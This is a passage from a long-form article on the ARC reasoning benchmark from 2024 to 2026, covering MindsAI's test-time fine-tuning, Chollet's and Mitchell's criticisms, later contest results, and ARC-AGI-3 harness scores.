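Li and colleagues present their result as contradicting MindsAI, while Cole and Osman cite it as support for TTFT. The table partly supports both readings. Test-time training raised direct prediction's score by ten points and put it slightly ahead of the programs, as MindsAI would have expected. But adding the programs raised the score by almost 14 points more, so a solver that only predicts grids misses many puzzles that programs can solve.

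Better test-time training closes some of that gap. Akyürek and colleagues report that the direct-prediction network had solved 42.2% of the puzzles the program writer could solve, and that their method raised this to 73.5%. The program writer still added about nine points to their best score, or roughly 36 of 400 puzzles.

MindsAI's choice made more sense under the contest's limits than it would have with unlimited computing power. To run on the contest's hardware, Li and colleagues had to drop test-time training and sample only a few hundred programs per puzzle. Their direct prediction then scored 18% on the private test set, their programs 4% and the two combined 19%. Barbadillo spent about three weeks recreating 285 training puzzles in code, then tried to train his model to write programs. It solved 5% of the public evaluation puzzles and one private puzzle, in what he calls a lucky submission.

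### From 41% to 58%

In July 2024 MindsAI scored 41% on the private test set, the first score above 40%. On 30 August ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 6* (2024) announced MindsAI's third record in a row and a 13% increase in the world record. This implies a score of about 46%, whether the 13% means percentage points above June's 33% or a proportional rise from July's 41%. The guests had forecast that accuracy would pass 50%, and MindsAI had 55.5% when the contest ended in November.

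Cole and Osman give 58% as their highest 2024 score on the same test set, but do not explain why it differs from 55.5%. ARC Prize describes 55.5% as the record set during the contest, and the 2025 paper attributes 58% to the "final version" of the system. The contest result is therefore 55.5%, and the 58% probably comes from a run after the contest closed. The two scores differ by only two or three puzzles.

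Both figures are well above the 39% in the paper's experiments. Cole and Osman attribute the increase to further optimisation and more training on ARC puzzles, but don't say how much each contributed. The contest also allowed 12 hours of computing instead of two. The experiments show how much TTFT and AIRV added to a system that solved 39 puzzles, but they don't explain the additional 16 to 19 points.

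MindsAI had the highest score in 2024 but is not among the official winners, because the rules required winners to publish their code and the team chose not to. A team called the ARChitects won the $25,000 first prize with 53.5%. Barbadillo, third on the scoreboard, took second prize. In March 2025, after MindsAI had become part of Tufa Labs, a research company in Zurich, Osman said on Machine Learning Street Talk that $25,000 was not enough to justify sharing the full system. ARC Prize acknowledged that its incentives did not suit research startups.

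The ARChitects' entry also used test-time training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The team's published code came within two points of MindsAI's contest score on the same private puzzles, so the case for the technique does not depend on MindsAI's system, which outsiders couldn't inspect. MindsAI accepted the open-source condition in 2025, when it took third prize on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

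## Critics, replies and later ARC results, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2024 several teams had shown that test-time fine-tuning raises ARC scores, but people still disagreed about what those scores meant. Critics gave three reasons not to treat them as a success for language models. They argued that a language model can't solve new puzzles by prompting alone, and that training on large numbers of generated puzzles produces skill without intelligence. They also doubted whether a system that changes its weights during the test still counts as a language model.

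Chollet discussed Cole's system with Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, on the day ARC Prize launched and about a week before the Machine Learning Street Talk episode. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel asked about the system by name and suggested that if a model with only 240 million weights could score 35%, language models might soon master the test.

### Prompting alone

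Chollet told Patel that a language model is a large memory of patterns. Given a puzzle, it retrieves a stored method and applies it, which he called "program fetching". ARC requires a new method for each puzzle. He thought language models failed because the puzzles were unfamiliar. He did not think the format of the grids was the obstacle, because a model fine-tuned on some of the puzzles can solve small variations of them.

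Patel offered a different explanation, that models trained mostly on text might improve once they also learned from images. Chollet replied that this was an empirical question and the answer would come within months.

Greenblatt's GPT-4o result, announced a week later, tested the objection more directly, because GPT-4o's weights stayed fixed throughout. Mitchell sets out his method in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*:

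1. Greenblatt wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a 50-page thesis. It showed each grid as an image and in several text formats, and included handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning.
2. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle.
3. The system picked the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o where their outputs were wrong, and asked for corrections. This produced about 3,000 more programs.
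4. A vote among the programs that reproduced the demonstrations selected three answers.

Greenblatt scored about 50% on a random sample of 100 public puzzles, so his score on all 400 could plausibly have been between about 40% and 60%. MindsAI's system had scored 54% on the full set, so the two results were roughly similar.

This counts against the strict form of the objection. A model with fixed weights solved many puzzles, and prior exposure is an unlikely explanation because the method later did equally well on hidden ones. But Greenblatt's method involved more than "prompting alone". Any single program from GPT-4o was unlikely to be right, so the system needed thousands of attempts and an automatic check against the demonstrations. Some readers gave most of the credit to Greenblatt's prompts and code. He partly agreed, but replied that the method would not work without GPT-4o or a similarly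 capable model.

Mitchell wrote that it was "not clear to me that this method actually does any abstraction". She compared it to computer chess, in which programs search huge numbers of moves, while good human players recognise the kind of position and search very little. "The better one is at abstraction, the less search one has to do," she wrote. By that standard, writing 8,000 programs for a puzzle suggests that the ability to abstract is missing, even when one of the programs works.

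### Practice on generated puzzles

Chollet mainly criticized Cole's method for needing training on millions of generated ARC puzzles. If some of those overlap with the test, he told Patel, "You're still using memorization." He said a five-year-old who has never taken an IQ test and knows only about things like objects, counting and symmetry would still do much better than the model.

Chollet's comparison with people is less certain than he made it sound. He estimated that a five-year-old could solve over half of ARC and said that average adults scored about 85%. Mitchell traces a similar figure, 84%, to a study that used 40 of the easier training puzzles, and thinks it is probably too high for the evaluation sets. People average about 60% on the public evaluation puzzles, so a five-year-old might well solve fewer than half of those.

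Patel objected that people practise too, since nobody learns algebra without years of drills. Chollet agreed that reasoning needs stored knowledge. But he argued that adding more knowledge only increases skill, because the number of possible tasks is infinite and general intelligence is the ability to master any of them from very little data.

Cole and Osman replied in their 2025 paper that practice teaches a model how to approach a puzzle, but the model still has to work out the rule. Chollet's remark that Cole's method scores "like 1-2%" without test-time fine-tuning gives them some support, because a model that has practised on millions of puzzles and still fails almost every new one can't have memorized the solutions. The objection still has some force, because test-time training works best on a network that has already practised on similar puzzles, and Chollet's definition of intelligence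 discounts that practice.

Mitchell's broader worry about the contest was that competitors, offered $500,000 for a score of 85%, might find ways to raise their scores that had little to do with abstraction. She cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. She thought MindsAI's rise from 34% to 43% during 2024 came largely from using more computing power to generate and train on more examples. She considered it an open question whether the approach would be relevant to abstraction and analogy in the real world.

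One version of MindsAI's system solved 39 private puzzles in two hours on a single processor, so heavy computing during the test was not essential. That version had trained extensively beforehand, though, so Mitchell's point about training still stands. She suggested continually changing the hidden puzzles, which would make it harder to tailor a method to them.

### Changing the weights during the test

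Chollet was much more positive about the other half of Cole's method, fine-tuning on each test puzzle. He told Patel, "That's really what's unlocking performance," and was fascinated that it worked so well.

Chollet still classed Cole's work as part of "a branch of LLM approaches" (LLM stands for large language model). But he treated learning during the test as what ordinary language models lack, so in his view MindsAI's score was not a success for them. Patel said that people who expect larger models to keep improving often think such adaptation will be fairly easy to add. Chollet answered, "It is everything. It is the important part."

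The addition is a small engineering change, since it only continues the model's training for a short time, but it has a larger effect on what the score measures. Chollet's 2019 definition locates intelligence in the process that learns. MindsAI's entry includes that process, so its score is evidence about learning in a way that a single answer from a model with fixed weights is not. This is a reason to distinguish the two kinds of system, whatever they are called.

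### o3 and Chollet's position

In their technical report on the 2024 contest, Chollet, Knoop and others took the same position as Chollet had in his June interview. They argued that progress towards general intelligence had stalled from 2020 to early 2024, while models grew larger and memorized more data.

Chollet returned to Machine Learning Street Talk in January 2025. The contents list for the episode, *Francois Chollet - ARC reflections - NeurIPS 2024*, includes test-time training as one of "Two Winning Approaches" and, in a later chapter, "Overfitting Concerns". He had raised both subjects with Patel. According to the episode notes, he knew about a new result from OpenAI's o3 when he recorded the interview but was not allowed to discuss it.

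o3 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. In December 2024 a preview version scored 75.7% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at a cost of $200 each, according to Jeremy Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. Berman's own system had taken first place with 53.6% two weeks earlier. A second o3 run, with about 172 times as much computing, scored 87.5%.

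Estimates of the cost vary widely. The software developer Simon Willison started from $6,677 for the smaller run on the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, and calculated that the larger run would have cost about $1.15 million. Berman's figure per puzzle is roughly 12 times higher, which would raise that total in proportion. MindsAI's system, by contrast, had to run on the contest's limited hardware.

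In a passage that Willison quotes, Chollet speculated that o3 performs "natural language program search and execution within token space". This means it tries many lines of reasoning, written in ordinary language, and follows the promising ones. If so, o3 adapts to a puzzle through the text it writes, without changing its weights.

Chollet consistently held that a system has to work out something new during the test. His view of which systems met this standard appears to have changed, since in June he had described language models as mostly fetching stored programs. He had also told Patel he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year, but o3's larger run passed that mark in six months. He had said he would want to know how any such score came about, and o3's enormous use of computing power gave him a reason to ask.

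### ARC-AGI-2

For the 2025 contest, ARC Prize switched to ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the grid format but has harder puzzles. The final scores on its private test set, listed in *ARC Prize 2025*, were far below the previous year's.

| Place | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2 | The ARChitects | 16.53% |
| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% |
| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% |
| 5 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 6.53% |

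MindsAI's score fell from 55.5% because the puzzles were harder, and its method remained competitive. The top three entries all used test-time training. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, built on the ARChitects' 2024 entry and added large amounts of generated data. NVIDIA credits the win to that data, test-time training and careful engineering. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar solver that transforms the puzzles, trains LoRA weights on each one and scores answers across the transformed copies.

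Systems that did not change the model's weights scored higher but cost much more to run. The winning contest entry cost $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. Berman reached 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per puzzle, by having Grok-4 write instructions in plain English. Other copies of the model followed the instructions on the demonstration pairs, and the system scored the results. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq scored 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with GPT-5.2 for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

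Berman's method has the same basic structure as Greenblatt's, in which a model proposes many solutions and the demonstrations are used to check them. Its success makes it harder to argue that a model with fixed weights can't handle new puzzles, but it doesn't address Mitchell's complaint about search.

The contest scores caught up in 2026. Hamza Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Four teams passed 85%, and Tufa Labs, the company that MindsAI had joined, came second. The winning systems run offline, so they can't have called the largest commercial models. Faisal also mentions a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. This result suggests that a moderate score doesn't require the broad knowledge of a large language model.

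### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with simple video games. A player receives a 64×64 grid of colours and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. MindsAI's method for the original puzzles could not gather information this way.

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 preview contest in summer 2025 with StochasticGoose. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* gives its score as 12.58%, with 18 levels completed across three hidden games. The runner-up scored 6.71% and completed 13 levels. Dries Smit led the development, with Cole as adviser and reviewer. StochasticGoose used brute force, limited to actions that changed the picture. Scarfe, who later interviewed the Tufa team, reports that the system's performance collapsed once the organisers began to score efficiency.

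The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people need on their first play. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. At launch, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game and that the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on the hidden games by July was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

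Much of the later improvement came from changes to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program's predictions against what had happened, and use it to plan. They scored about 99% without changing the models' weights. However, the games were public, and the researchers replayed low-scoring ones with a stronger model and kept the better result.

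OpenAI's next model reached a similar score on hidden games, but only with one of ARC Prize's two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In its working notes, it wrote down how each game worked as logical rules, using a shorthand it had developed itself. By most ordinary standards, this is learning on the fly.

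Tufa Labs also moved towards programs. Its system "The Duck", which won a mid-contest prize in June 2026, uses an open language model with 27 billion weights that plays by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team found hand-made tools made the system worse. Cole and Osman had preferred direct prediction to written programs for the original puzzles. Scarfe names neither of them among the Tufa team members, so The Duck doesn't show whether they changed their minds.

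### Best scores in December 2026

Both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were already "effectively saturated" by March 2026, in the words of The Decoder. The other scores below come from Faisal.

| Test | Best score | System | Updates weights during the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Close to the maximum | Recent reasoning models | Not needed |
| ARC-AGI-2, private contest puzzles | 91.25% | Fields Model | Unclear |
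| ARC-AGI-3, offline contest | 72.56% | Tufa Labs | Unclear |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 | No |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra | No |

The harnesses for commercial models save notes or reasoning but do not retrain the model. It is less clear whether the contest winners retrain theirs, because Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", and adaptation can mean either updating the weights or improving the notes. The clearest successes for weight updates are therefore still the 2024 and 2025 contests, in which small models had to run on limited hardware.
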